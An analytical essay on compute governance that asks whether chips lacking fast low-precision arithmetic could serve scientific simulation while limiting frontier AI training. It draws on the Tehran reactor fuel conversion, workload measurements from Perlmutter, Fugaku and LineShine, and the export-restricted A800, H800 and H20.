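A reactor that uses fuel enriched to less than 20 per cent can still give a country a reason to enrich uranium right up to that line. The United States gave Iran a research reactor and weapons-grade fuel in 1967, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tehran Research Reactor*. It stopped supplying the fuel after the 1979 revolution. PBS's *Timeline of Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2010) records that Argentina agreed in May 1987 to supply a new core for $5.5 million. Argentine engineers converted the reactor to use fuel enriched to just under 20 per cent. NTI's *Tehran Research Reactor* dates the conversion to 1987, while Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Milestones* dates the fuel agreement to 1988. Both give the amount of uranium as 115.8 kilograms.

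By 2009 the fuel was running low. The IAEA proposed that Iran hand over most of its low-enriched uranium, which Russia and France would turn into fuel for the reactor. Iran agreed at first and then refused. In February 2010 it began enriching uranium to 20% itself, saying it needed the uranium to make the fuel. Other governments objected, and Iran Watch's *Iran Begins Production of 20 Percent Enriched Uranium* lists Japan, Russia and Australia among them. Iran loaded its first home-made fuel into the reactor in 2012.

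Uranium enriched to 20% is most of the way to weapons grade. In natural uranium, each kilogram of uranium-235 is mixed with about 140 kilograms of uranium-238. At 20% enrichment, only four kilograms of uranium-238 are left, so the enrichment plant has removed about 97% of the uranium-238 it must remove to reach weapons grade.

Iran did need fuel, since it loaded the fuel it made. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, Iran later turned much of its nearly-20% stock into fuel or prepared it for that use, and diluted the rest to 5% or less. But Iran went on to enrich uranium to 60%. The IAEA estimated that it held 441 kilograms at that level before the airstrikes of June 2025, which Scientific American describes as enough for ten weapons after further enrichment. The Tehran reactor has no use for 60% uranium, so its fuel needs cannot explain that stock. Inspectors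 have not been able to confirm how much of it survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran*.

Blaming the conversion for this would be unfair, because if the reactor had still needed 93% fuel, Iran could have used the same argument to enrich to 93%. The problem arose because Iran had a lawful use for 20% uranium, a plant that could make it and no foreign supplier it would accept. The same could happen with chips, because a factory that makes advanced processors for simulation can generally make AI accelerators too. A government that wanted to keep such a factory could point to its laboratories' needs. A reliable foreign supply of permitted chips would weaken that argument, provided the government was willing to depend on it.

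### What training needs from a chip

Uranium has a floor at about 6%, but chips have no equivalent. Any processor that can multiply and add can train a model, given enough processors and enough time. A hardware limit can only make training slower or more expensive, and its effect depends on which of the chip's capabilities it restricts.

The speed of low-precision matrix arithmetic matters most. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 67 trillion operations a second in double precision and 990 trillion at 16 bits. A laboratory that buys H100s for their double-precision speed therefore also gets nearly 15 times that speed for training AI models, even if it has no use for it. Many simulations would lose little if a chip had no low-precision matrix units, but scientists who use AI methods would lose a great deal.

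Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can fetch numbers from its memory. An H100 fetches about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it has to perform about 300 low-precision operations on each byte to keep its matrix units busy. Training can do this, because multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations on only 100 million bytes of data, or nearly 1,400 operations per byte. Many simulations perform only a few operations on each number before they need the next one, which is a large part of why LineShine was so slow on TOP500's third test. Halving the bandwidth could nearly halve the speed of such a simulation while leaving much of a training run unaffected, so restricting bandwidth would probably harm science more than AI.

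Reducing memory capacity would not help much either. A common training method stores about 16 bytes per weight, so a model with a trillion weights needs 16 trillion bytes, the memory of 200 H100s. Frontier clusters have tens of thousands of chips. If each chip had half the memory, developers would have to split the model into smaller pieces and send more data between chips, but they could still train it. A simulation that already filled its machine's memory would have to use a coarser grid.

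The links between chips are a better candidate. During training, groups of chips, each holding a copy of the model, work on different data and then combine their corrections to the weights. With a trillion weights at two bytes each, every copy produces two trillion bytes of corrections at every step. Many simulations send much less. A chip that handles a block of atmosphere 200 cells on each side has eight million cells, but its neighbours mostly need only the 240,000 or so on the surface. Slower links would therefore affect training more than this kind of simulation. But they would also badly slow scientific codes in which every chip exchanges data with every other, as in large Fourier transforms, and AI developers could adapt by combining their corrections less often.

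Low-precision speed is thus the obvious thing to remove, with slower links as a possible addition for laboratories whose codes can tolerate them.

### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory has a machine that can only do double-precision arithmetic, with a peak speed of 10^18 operations a second. This is a little over half of what El Capitan achieves on the TOP500's main test. Suppose also that:

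- each small multiplication in training takes up a full double-precision operation, so the machine gains nothing from low precision;
- it averages 30% of its peak speed;
- it does no other work until training is finished;
- its memory and links are good enough to sustain that speed.

The machine then completes 3 × 10^17 useful operations a second. At that rate, a training run takes about 39 days for 10^24 operations, 13 months for 10^25 and 10.6 years for 10^26.

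| Case | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 39 days | 13 months | 10.6 years |
| 15% of peak speed | 77 days | 2.1 years | 21 years |
| 45% of peak speed | 26 days | 8 months | 7 years |
| Ten such machines, linked | 4 days | 39 days | 13 months |
| Low precision 3.6 times as fast, as on LineShine | 11 days | 3.5 months | 2.9 years |
| Low precision 9 times as fast, as on El Capitan | 4 days | 43 days | 14 months |
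| Low precision 24 times as fast, as on SoftBank's machine | 1.6 days | 16 days | 5 months |

The last three rows use ratios from TOP500's mixed-precision test, which is only a rough stand-in for training. Utilisation is hard to predict, but tripling it from 15% to 45% only cuts the time to a third, while the number of machines and their speed at low precision can change the result by a factor of ten or more.

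To finish 10^26 operations in 100 days, a developer would need 39 of the double-precision machines, or about 39,000 H100s. This number is the example's closest equivalent to a critical mass, but it depends on the length of the run. A 200-day run would need half as many. No laboratory is likely to own 39 such machines, though a large country might, and a government could take over several at once. A long run on one machine would be hard to hide, however, because the scientists who normally use it would get no computing time for months.

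The assumption about precision is the most fragile. Most ordinary processors run 32-bit arithmetic at twice their 64-bit speed, which would halve every time in the first row. Even a processor with only double-precision units might be faster than the example assumes, because a double-precision number has 53 significant bits, enough to pack two products of 8-bit numbers into a single multiplication. A skilled programmer could probably get some speedup this way, though less than twofold because unpacking the results takes extra work. An inspector would have to test a machine's low-precision performance rather than rely on the manufacturer's label.

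### Two ways to count the same machine

American export controls measure chips by total processing performance, which is speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An H100 scores 990 × 16, or 15,840. The example machine scores 1,000,000 × 64, or 64 million, which makes it equivalent to about 4,040 H100s. Measured by operations per second alone, it is equivalent to about 1,010.

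For training, 1,010 H100s is the better figure, because training gains nothing from the extra 48 bits. For science, the machine can do the double-precision matrix arithmetic of about 15,000 H100s. A laboratory that bought it instead of those H100s would have the same double-precision speed but less than a tenth of the training capacity.

Multiplying by bit length makes sense for AI accelerators. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so it gets the same score either way, and a manufacturer can't lower the score by quoting the longer format. The method doesn't work for hardware that can't replace its long operations with a larger number of short ones. If a rule allowed each site 2,000 H100-equivalents, for example, the double-precision machine would be legal by raw operations but illegal by total processing performance. The official measure would penalise the hardware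 that a conversion programme would encourage laboratories to buy. Anyone drafting a treaty threshold in H100-equivalents would have to specify which measure it uses.

Counting raw operations is also flawed, because it gives a 4-bit operation the same weight as a 16-bit one. A government could instead time each machine on a standard training job. That would measure training speed directly, but only with the software used in the test, and the owner could later speed up the machine by improving the software.

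### How better methods move the line

All these times assume that training methods stay the same, but developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. The double-precision machine would get much closer to frontier training without any new chips.

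| Operations the result takes today | Time if training starts now | Starting in one year | Starting in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 39 days | 6 days | 26 hours |
| 10^25 | 13 months | 64 days | 11 days |
| 10^26 | 10.6 years | 21 months | 3.5 months |

Nobody would start the ten-year run, because it would be quicker to wait for better methods. With a sixfold gain each year, the fastest plan is to wait about 20 months and then train for about seven, which would give a result in a little over two years. If the gain were only threefold a year, the fastest plan would take about three years. In both cases, the protection is much shorter than first calculated.

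A limit of 10^26 operations may also be too high for the present frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released this year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A model that took 3 × 10^25 would need about three years on the double-precision machine, even with today's methods. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in ability, and that outsiders usually overestimate how much computing Anthropic's models take. A regulator who relied on public estimates might therefore set a limit too high.

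The erosion may be slower in practice. Some efficient designs save arithmetic by using more memory and more communication between chips, so a machine with slow links would not get the full benefit. Finding better methods also takes many experiments, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If a cap meant fewer experiments, methods would probably improve more slowly. A laboratory on training-limited hardware would also benefit only from methods it knew about. Many methods now spread through papers and open models, but companies might publish less under a cap.

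Better training methods also help the owners of accelerators, so a machine without low-precision units would stay about 15 times slower at training than H100s with the same double-precision speed, however good the methods became. Training-limited hardware could therefore work for years if the purpose of a cap were to keep laboratories well behind the leading companies. But if the cap were meant to stop anyone from training a model above some fixed level of danger, the factor of 15 would delay them by only about 18 months, assuming methods improved sixfold each year.

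A regulator could try to keep up by tightening the limit. For a result that takes 10^26 operations today to keep taking 10.6 years, the largest permitted machine would have to shrink from 10^18 operations a second to 1.7 × 10^17 after one year and 2.8 × 10^16 after two. By then it would be about 1.5% as fast as El Capitan, and the limit would block the scientific work it was meant to allow. Limiting how many machines one owner may link together, and checking what those machines run, would do less damage. Hafstad's rule of 1954, which restricted both the grade of uranium and the amount each country could hold, is probably a better model for chips than the 20% line on its own.

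## Workload measurements: what scientific computing needs from its hardware

Removing fast low-precision arithmetic from a chip would considerably slow AI training, but laboratories would want such a chip only if their own programs ran well on it. Several research groups have measured which parts of a processor scientific programs use. The results are mostly encouraging for scientists who run ordinary simulations, but much less so for those who train AI models.

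### Early measurements of idle hardware

In the late 2010s, chip makers began replacing double-precision units with units for the lower-precision arithmetic that AI uses. Two Intel processors came close to isolating the effect of this change. Knights Landing had a peak of 2.66 trillion double-precision operations a second. Knights Mill had nearly the same design, but Intel replaced one of the two vector units in each core with units for neural networks, which cut the peak to 1.73 trillion.

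Domke, Matsumura and colleagues (2018), in *Double-precision FPUs in High-Performance Computing*, ran 20 small programs on both Knights Landing and Knights Mill. The programs came from collections that American and Japanese laboratories use when choosing new machines, and most imitate the main calculation of a real scientific code. Most ran about as fast on Knights Mill, even though it has a third less double-precision speed. Knights Mill also had 72 cores against 64 and a slightly faster clock, which probably hid some of the loss. On Knights Landing, every program used less than 10.5% of the chip's peak, and only six seemed to depend mainly on calculation speed.

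In 2016, NASA considered upgrading its Pleiades supercomputer to processors with twice the peak speed but almost the same memory bandwidth. NASA staff found that their applications would gain very little, so the agency upgraded only part of the machine.

A second study, *Matrix Engines for High Performance Computing* (Domke, Vatai and colleagues, 2020), examined matrix units by timing how long 77 benchmark programs spent multiplying dense matrices, which have few zeros. Only ten programs used dense matrix routines. If a supercomputer divided its time equally among the 77, it would spend 3.5% of it on matrix multiplication. This figure is probably too low for a real machine, because the 77 included a compiler, a chess program and a video encoder.

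The same researchers also weighted their results by each field's use of Japan's K computer. They estimated that matrix units four times as fast as its ordinary hardware would have saved 5.3% of the machine's time, and infinitely fast ones 7.1%. For Argonne's machines, the fourfold speedup would have saved 11.5%. The K computer's saving could have been much higher, since its job records show that programs containing matrix-multiplication routines took up 53% of its time, but nobody recorded how much of that time was spent in the routines.

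Neural networks were very different. In the same study, the language model BERT ran 3.4 times as fast when it could use matrix units at low precision. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes the contribution of ordinary arithmetic units to modern AI training as negligible compared with that of matrix units.

### Why memory limits so many simulations

Suppose a program simulates heat spreading through a block of metal. At each time step, it calculates every cell's new temperature from the old temperatures of that cell and its six neighbours, which takes about eight additions and multiplications. The chip has to read the cell's old temperature from memory and write the new one back, at eight bytes each. Even if it keeps the neighbours' values in its own fast storage, it performs only about half an operation per byte moved. A large block has billions of cells, far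 more than that storage can hold, so the chip has to read everything from memory again at the next step.

Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, can move 1.555 trillion bytes a second to and from memory and perform 9.7 trillion ordinary double-precision operations a second. A program that performs half an operation per byte can therefore run at no more than 0.78 trillion operations a second, or 8% of the peak, so halving the chip's arithmetic speed would not slow it.

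Roofline analysis compares a program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs per byte, with the chip's own balance. For the A100, that balance is 9.7 trillion operations per second divided by 1.555 trillion bytes per second, or about 6.2 operations per byte. Programs below that figure are memory-bound, and programs above it are compute-bound.

A program that is memory-bound on one chip may be compute-bound on another, because the balance depends on the chip. In *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (2026), Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues measured 47 test cases from 11 programs and benchmarks on a recent AMD accelerator and found that most were memory-bound. They then projected the results onto newer chips designed mainly for AI. About 50 of the 131 calculations they had measured would become compute-bound on Nvidia's Rubin, which has a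 balance of only 1.5 double-precision operations per byte. About 100 would become compute-bound on AMD's MI455X, which has a balance of 0.21.

All these researchers work for AMD, which sells accelerators with strong double precision and so has a commercial interest. But one of AMD's own chips does worst in their projection. Their results limit what we can infer from the idle units in Knights Landing. Scientists could spare a third of their double-precision speed, but most would notice if they lost nearly all of it. Training-limited hardware would therefore need high memory bandwidth and a fair amount of double precision, which AI-oriented chips increasingly lack.

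Matsuoka (2026), in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, disagrees, arguing from a performance model that low-precision matrix units could do most of this work by imitating double precision, with exceptions such as three-dimensional Fourier transforms. If he is right, the units that a chip policy would remove could become useful for simulation as well. (Matsuoka directs Japan's RIKEN computing centre and was a co-author of both of the Domke studies.)

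### What the users of Perlmutter run

The choice of benchmarks can bias a result. Świrydowicz and colleagues estimate that dense matrix work makes up less than 10% of scientific computing, but none of their 11 programs does quantum chemistry or calculates the electronic structure of materials, and both fields rely heavily on dense matrix work. Monitoring everything that runs on a real machine avoids this problem.

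Two studies measured GPU workloads on Perlmutter, a supercomputer at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in Berkeley, California, which has 1,792 nodes with four A100 GPUs each. Austin, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *System-Wide Roofline Profiling*, collected hardware readings from more than 135,000 jobs in July 2024, covering over 650 applications. They estimated that two-thirds of all operations were in double precision, a third in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.5% in 16-bit arithmetic. Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, examined 75,703 jobs from March 2025. Of these, 44% used only the ordinary double-precision units, and another 18% used those together with the matrix units.

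The figure of 0.5% for 16-bit arithmetic may be too low, because Perlmutter's monitoring records how busy the matrix units are but not which precision they are using. Austin and colleagues assumed that nearly all the matrix work was in double precision, partly because they saw so little 16-bit arithmetic elsewhere on the chip. But AI training does most of its 16-bit arithmetic inside the matrix units. An A100's matrix units are 16 times as fast at 16 bits as at 64, so if only a tenth of the recorded matrix activity was 16-bit, it would account for about a third of all the operations on the machine.

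The two studies also seem to disagree about memory. Cankur and colleagues classed 81% of jobs as memory-bound, while Austin and colleagues classed only 46% of their measurements that way. Much of the gap probably arises because Cankur and colleagues compared memory traffic with double-precision arithmetic alone, while Austin and colleagues compared it with all kinds of arithmetic combined. When Austin and colleagues counted only ordinary double-precision arithmetic, 62% of their measurements were memory-bound. The studies also covered different months, and one counted whole jobs while the other counted seconds of GPU time. Memory seems to limit between half and four-fifths of the work on Perlmutter, so faster arithmetic would still help a large minority of its users.

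Perlmutter's users also rely on matrix units much more than the 2020 study suggests. Matrix units performed about 30% of the operations that Austin and colleagues counted. That isn't directly comparable with 3.5% of running time, but the difference is large. The hardware had also changed in between, as the A100 was Nvidia's first chip with matrix units that worked in double precision. *Accelerating High-Order Finite Element Simulations at Extreme Scale with FP64 Tensor Cores* (2026) describes large gains from these units in density functional theory, a method for calculating the properties of molecules and materials. It also applies them to a tsunami early-warning system that won the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for large scientific computations. A rule against all matrix units would hurt these users, but a rule against only the fast low-precision ones would have little effect on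 them.

The Perlmutter data also help judge the effect of slower links between chips, the other restriction that might hold back training. About 85% of jobs ran on a single node, so slower links between nodes would hardly affect them. But the larger jobs used a disproportionate share of the machine's time, and some are probably the simulations that scientists most need a supercomputer for.

Both studies covered only Perlmutter's GPU nodes. The machine also has 3,072 CPU-only nodes, and the scientists who use those already work without accelerators.

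### Leading machines without accelerators

Fugaku, at RIKEN in Kobe, was the world's fastest supercomputer in 2020. It runs on 158,976 general-purpose processors with fast memory in the same package and no matrix units. Its age shows on the TOP500's main test, where it reached 442 petaflops while drawing almost 30 megawatts, according to TOP500's *June 2026* (2026). El Capitan was four times as fast and drew about the same power.

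However, Fugaku still ranks third in the world on the test that resembles data-heavy applications, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026). The table compares it with LineShine, the Chinese machine that also has no accelerators, and with four machines that have them. The last column gives each machine's score on this test divided by its listed power.

| Machine | Accelerators | Main test (gigaflops per watt) | Data-heavy test (petaflops) | Data-heavy test (petaflops per megawatt) |
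|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPC7, Italy | AMD | 65.4 | 5.95 | 0.68 |
| El Capitan, United States | AMD | 60.9 | 17.41 | 0.59 |
| Frontier, United States | AMD | 55.0 | 14.05 | 0.57 |
| Fugaku, Japan | None | 14.8 | 16.00 | 0.54 |
| LineShine, China | None | 52.1 | 22.00 | 0.52 |
| Aurora, United States | Intel | 26.2 | 5.61 | 0.14 |

On the data-heavy test, Fugaku's performance per watt is within 10% of El Capitan's, although Fugaku is several years older. The last column is approximate because the operators measured power during the main test, and the machines may draw less during the data-heavy one. The data-heavy test is an extreme case, and a compute-bound code would do much worse on Fugaku. Still, these results are good evidence that a laboratory with memory-bound codes could give up accelerators without a much larger electricity bill.

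Researchers have used LineShine for a wide range of science. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) describes a model of the whole Earth's atmosphere, ocean, land and ice at a resolution of one kilometre, which simulates about one year per day of computing. Other teams have simulated turbulence near a wall, a magnetic material with 1.34 trillion atoms, and a network of 86 billion neurons, about as many as in a human brain. Work done on LineShine led to 14 submissions for the Gordon Bell prizes, six of which became finalists. Dongarra's account draws largely on what the machine's designers told him, but *ISC'26 recap* (Lockwood, 2026) mentions a researcher from outside China who was already using LineShine and found it productive.

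It is less clear how far LineShine counts as training-limited. Lockwood calls it a traditional 64-bit machine for simulation, while Dongarra calls it a convergence of scientific computing and AI. Its processors' matrix units run about four times as fast at 16 bits as at 64, compared with nearly 15 times for an H100. The whole machine still has a 16-bit peak of about 11 exaflops, roughly that of 11,000 H100s. At 30% of peak, it would complete a training run of 10^26 operations in just under a year. Fugaku, whose 16-bit peak is about 2.1 exaflops, would need nearly five years.

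A policymaker might care most about how much scientific performance a machine offers per unit of training capacity. For every thousand H100-equivalents, Fugaku provides about 7.4 petaflops on the data-heavy test and LineShine about 2.0. El Capitan provides at most 1.0, based on the low estimate of its training capacity from the mixed-precision test. On this measure, Fugaku is the best existing model for training-limited hardware. However, RIKEN isn't planning another machine like it and has chosen to include Nvidia GPUs in Fugaku's successor, which is due around 2030 (Science Japan, 2025).

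### Science that depends on AI

For a growing number of scientists, low-precision matrix arithmetic is the main research tool. Models that predict the weather or the shape of a protein learn from data much as language models do, and they use the same chips. NERSC's benchmark programs for its next supercomputer, Doudna, include DeepCAM, which trains a neural network to recognise weather patterns in climate simulations. Austin and colleagues found that DeepCAM was the only program they tested that used 16-bit arithmetic, and the only one that never used double precision.

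Firm figures for AI's share of scientific machine time are hard to find. In 2017, the main machine-learning packages accounted for less than 0.3% of the workload at NERSC. The number of people using TensorFlow, one of those packages, quadrupled over the following year. In a survey of 168 people, 120 said they used NERSC for machine learning or wanted to.

The Perlmutter data give a rough idea of AI's share of the workload in 2025. AI training typically uses matrix units, often with some 32-bit arithmetic, and needs little double precision. About 9% of the jobs that Cankur and colleagues studied fit that description. Some of these may not have been AI, and some AI jobs may have fallen into other groups. The figure is a share of jobs, so AI's share of machine time could be higher or lower.

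*Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) finds that about 16% of papers related to supercomputing used some AI methods by 2024. A paper can count even if AI played a small part in it, so this figure is a better measure of interest in AI than of how much computing AI uses.

Computing centres are planning for more AI work. NERSC (2025) lists AI training and inference alongside simulation in its plans for Doudna. Staff at the Swiss national centre write in *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (2025) that supercomputing facilities around the world are shifting towards the needs of AI. At a large supercomputing conference in June 2026, however, speakers seemed to Lockwood more comfortable treating scientific computing and AI as separate fields. One keynote was about digital twins, which are detailed computer models of real objects. Lockwood notes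 that most of these still rely on physics rather than on patterns learned from data.

AI is also becoming part of simulations, which makes it harder to separate the two kinds of work. In LineShine's Earth model, neural networks replace some of the most compute-intensive physics and reduce the computing required by 62%. Another team used LineShine to screen ten trillion possible drug compounds in under 23 hours, using an AI model to choose candidates and physical simulations to check some of them. Others are training models with billions of parameters to predict the forces between atoms.

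How much these scientists would lose without low-precision matrix units depends on their models. In the 2020 study, an older Nvidia chip multiplied large matrices 7.6 times as fast with these units as without them. Complete neural networks sped up less, about twofold for typical image models and three- to fourfold for the type of network behind language models, because the networks spent much of their time on other tasks. The speed gap between matrix units and the chip's other units has grown since then, so the loss today would probably be larger. Companies training frontier models put far more effort into keeping their matrix units in use than a small research group can. A restriction might therefore slow these companies more than a typical scientist, which would be the aim of a conversion programme.

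LineShine's AI projects show that scientists can do a lot of this work without conventional accelerators, but the projects depend on the machine's 11 exaflops of 16-bit arithmetic. A chip with slower low-precision arithmetic would be safer under a cap but worse for these projects.

### What it costs to move a code

A scientific code can have hundreds of thousands of lines, written over decades for whatever machines its authors had. To run well on a new kind of processor, it may need to arrange data in memory and divide up the work differently.

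The largest effort of this kind was the US Department of Energy's Exascale Computing Project, which prepared scientific software for machines such as Frontier, which gets most of its speed from GPUs. The project began in 2016 and cost about $1.8 billion over seven years. The reactor programme's main budget line, at its recent level, would take more than twelve years to provide that much. But the project also paid for new scientific features, shared software libraries and hardware research, so moving the codes themselves cost less than the total. Nobody seems to have published a reliable average cost per code.

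Moving these codes to training-limited hardware would probably take less work, because most of them started out on ordinary processors. Of the 500 machines on the June 2026 TOP500 list, 223 had no accelerators, so many scientific codes must still have versions that run without them. The hardest cases would be newer codes written only for one company's GPUs. Even their developers would avoid most of the work if a processor kept the GPU's programming model and left out the fast low-precision units.

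LineShine is the best recent evidence of how quickly teams can get scientific codes working on a new machine. By Lockwood's account, it came online at the end of 2025, and about six months later 14 teams had results good enough to submit for a prize. Its software works with widely used libraries, and its fast memory can act as a cache for the slower memory, so programmers don't have to manage it themselves. Some of the teams had probably prepared their codes in advance, and prize submissions come from unusually skilled groups, so an ordinary university group would probably need longer.

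AI software seems to have been harder to adapt. Tom's Hardware reports that developers had to redesign the calculations, their scheduling and the placement of data in memory to keep LineShine's matrix units in use. If that is typical, changing hardware would take AI developers more work than it would take people running simulations. But frontier companies could manage that work and would have to do it only once.

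Laboratories also change architectures fairly often without any policy requiring it. NERSC's Cori, from 2016, used processors with many small cores. Perlmutter followed in 2020 with GPUs, and Doudna is due this year. NERSC users face a new type of machine every four to six years and have to adjust their codes anyway. A conversion programme that followed that schedule would have to pay only for the additional work caused by training-limited hardware.

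### Which work could move

| Work | Examples | Likely effect of training-limited hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Could move with little loss | Weather and climate physics, fluid flow, heat, seismic waves | Small, if memory bandwidth stays high and double precision stays adequate |
| Could move at a cost | Quantum chemistry and electronic structure | Slower if the chip has no double-precision matrix units |
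| Could move at a cost | Simulations with AI components | More computing for the same result, as much as 2.6 times in LineShine's Earth model |
| Could move at a cost | Codes written for one company's GPUs | Reprogramming, probably over several years |
| Could not move | Training large models for weather, proteins or materials | Many times slower, or out of reach |

The Perlmutter jobs give a very rough idea of how large these groups are. About half used only ordinary 64-bit or only ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and most of those could probably move with little loss. The 18% that combined double precision with matrix units might need hardware that still has double-precision matrix units. The 9% that used matrix units without double precision are the most likely to be unable to move. The remaining jobs, roughly 22%, used other combinations and are harder to classify. These are shares of jobs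 on one machine's GPUs in early 2025, and the AI group has probably grown since. A centre could report that 90% of its jobs ran normally after a hardware change even if the change had ended the work of nearly every group that trained its own models.

Scientists who only run finished models are in a better position than those who train them. As Lockwood explains, running a large language model requires high memory bandwidth, which training-limited hardware would have. A laboratory could use this hardware to run a model at a tolerable speed after someone else had trained it on accelerators. Anyone else with the same hardware could do this too, so a cap designed around training would do little to restrict the use of a dangerous model that already existed.

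Lockwood also points out that AI developers adapt their methods to whatever hardware is widely available. Within seven quarters of ChatGPT's release, they had found several ways to reduce the demands on memory from running a model. If training-limited chips became common in laboratories, scientists would have a strong reason to find training methods that suited those chips. Such methods would move some AI research out of the last row of the table, and other people could use them to train larger models on the same chips.

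## Market experience: chips deliberately limited for one use

In 2021, Nvidia tried to make its gaming cards bad at mining cryptocurrency. Since 2022, it has sold Chinese customers accelerators with some features cut back to comply with American export rules, which were meant to keep the hardware too weak for frontier training, and AI developers have had to adapt. These are the closest cases to a trial of training-limited hardware, but neither was meant to protect science, so they are better evidence about whether limits hold than about what scientists would lose.

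### The A800 and H800

The first American rule, from October 2022, restricted a chip only if it exceeded two limits at once. The research firm SemiAnalysis gives these as 4,800 for total processing performance (speed multiplied by bit length) and 600 billion bytes a second for links to other chips. Fortune (2023) reported that officials targeted fast links because they help chips work together in large clusters. The rule did not limit the processing speed of chips with slower links.

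Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and the H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links between chips. It introduced the H20 after the rules changed in 2023.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | Double-precision speed (trillion operations/s) | Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes/s) | Links within a server (billion bytes/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 19.5 | 2.0 | 600 |
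| A800 | 312 | 19.5 | 2.0 | 400 |
| H100 | 989 | 67 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H800 | 989 | About 1 | 3.35 | 400 |
| H20 | 148 | 1 | 4.0 | 900 |

The H800 also lost nearly all its double-precision performance. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to regulation. The likely reason is a separate part of the 2022 rules, which Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* describes as aimed at supercomputers with more than 100 petaflops of double precision in a limited space. The H800 was the reverse of training-limited hardware, because Nvidia removed the arithmetic that many simulations need and kept the arithmetic used to train AI.

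### Training DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The software developer Simon Willison gives the total as 2,788,000 chip-hours, at an estimated cost of $5.6 million. Training took about 57 days if all the chips ran throughout. Zhao and colleagues put the work at about 250 billion operations per token (a token is a word or part of one). DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about 3.7 × 10^24 operations. The double-precision machine in the earlier worked example would have needed about 143 days.

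Willison compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 11 times as many chip-hours to train on roughly the same amount of text. Most of that gap comes from the models' designs. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion, so Llama needs nearly ten times as many operations per token. Dividing operations by chip-hours gives about 370 trillion useful operations a second for each of DeepSeek's H800s and about 330 trillion for each of Meta's H100s. This comparison favors the H800 because DeepSeek did part of its arithmetic at 8 bits, which is faster. Still, the H800's slower links evidently reduced DeepSeek's training speed very little.

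One reason is that the cut applied only to traffic inside a server, each of which held eight of DeepSeek's chips. Even the reduced links inside a server carried 200 billion bytes a second in each direction (the table adds the two directions together), while the network between servers carried only about 50 billion per chip. Any large training run has to use that slower network anyway. DeepSeek's engineers also designed the model around the hardware. They avoided splitting single matrix multiplications across several chips, limited how many servers each token's data could be sent to, and arranged the work so that chips calculated on one batch while sending data for another.

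The H800 kept 44% of the H100's link speed, so its history is good evidence that a moderate cut fails but weak evidence about a severe one. A chip with a hundredth of the normal link speed, both inside and between servers, might be much harder to train AI models on, but it would also be useless for some simulations.

DeepSeek also had other hardware. SemiAnalysis estimated that it had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 full H100s, for training, research, trading and running models. The $5.6 million covers only the final training run. Experiments on better chips may have helped DeepSeek find the methods that made the H800s sufficient. If so, a developer with only limited chips would have found it harder to do the same.

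### From slower links to slower arithmetic

More than a year before V3 appeared, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the 2022 rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the test for links between chips and restricted any data-centre chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, which covered both the A800 and the H800.

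The agency also worried that customers would buy many small chips instead of a few large ones, so it added a test of performance density, which is a chip's processing performance divided by its area in square millimetres. Exporters had to notify the government in advance about chips somewhat below the main limit if their processing performance was at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

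Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just under the US export limits. Its 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second give it a performance score of 2,368, and its performance density is about 2.9. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* reports that only 78 of the 144 processing blocks in the underlying design were active.

Cutting arithmetic speed slowed training far more than cutting the links between chips had. At the same share of peak speed, DeepSeek's training run would have taken more than a year on 2,048 H20s. Finishing in 57 days would have required about 13,700. But limiting each chip achieved much less than it seemed to, because customers could still buy more chips. SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had made over a million H20s in nine months. A million H20s have about the same combined 16-bit speed as 150,000 H100s.

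The H20 was also very good at running trained models, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth. SemiAnalysis estimated that it ran large language models over 20% faster than the H100.

The H20 was a poor chip for science. The heat simulation described earlier performs about half an operation per byte, so the H20's memory could support 2 trillion operations a second, but its double-precision units could deliver only 1 trillion. The simulation would run on the H20 at about 60% of its H100 speed, even though the H20 has faster memory.

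The 2023 rule also restricted scientific hardware. SemiAnalysis lists AMD's MI250X, the accelerator in Frontier, among the chips the rule blocked. The MI250X has unusually strong double-precision performance. Under the official measure, even a chip that could do only double-precision arithmetic would reach the threshold of 4,800 at 75 trillion operations a second. A government that wanted makers to develop scientific chips would first have to change this measure.

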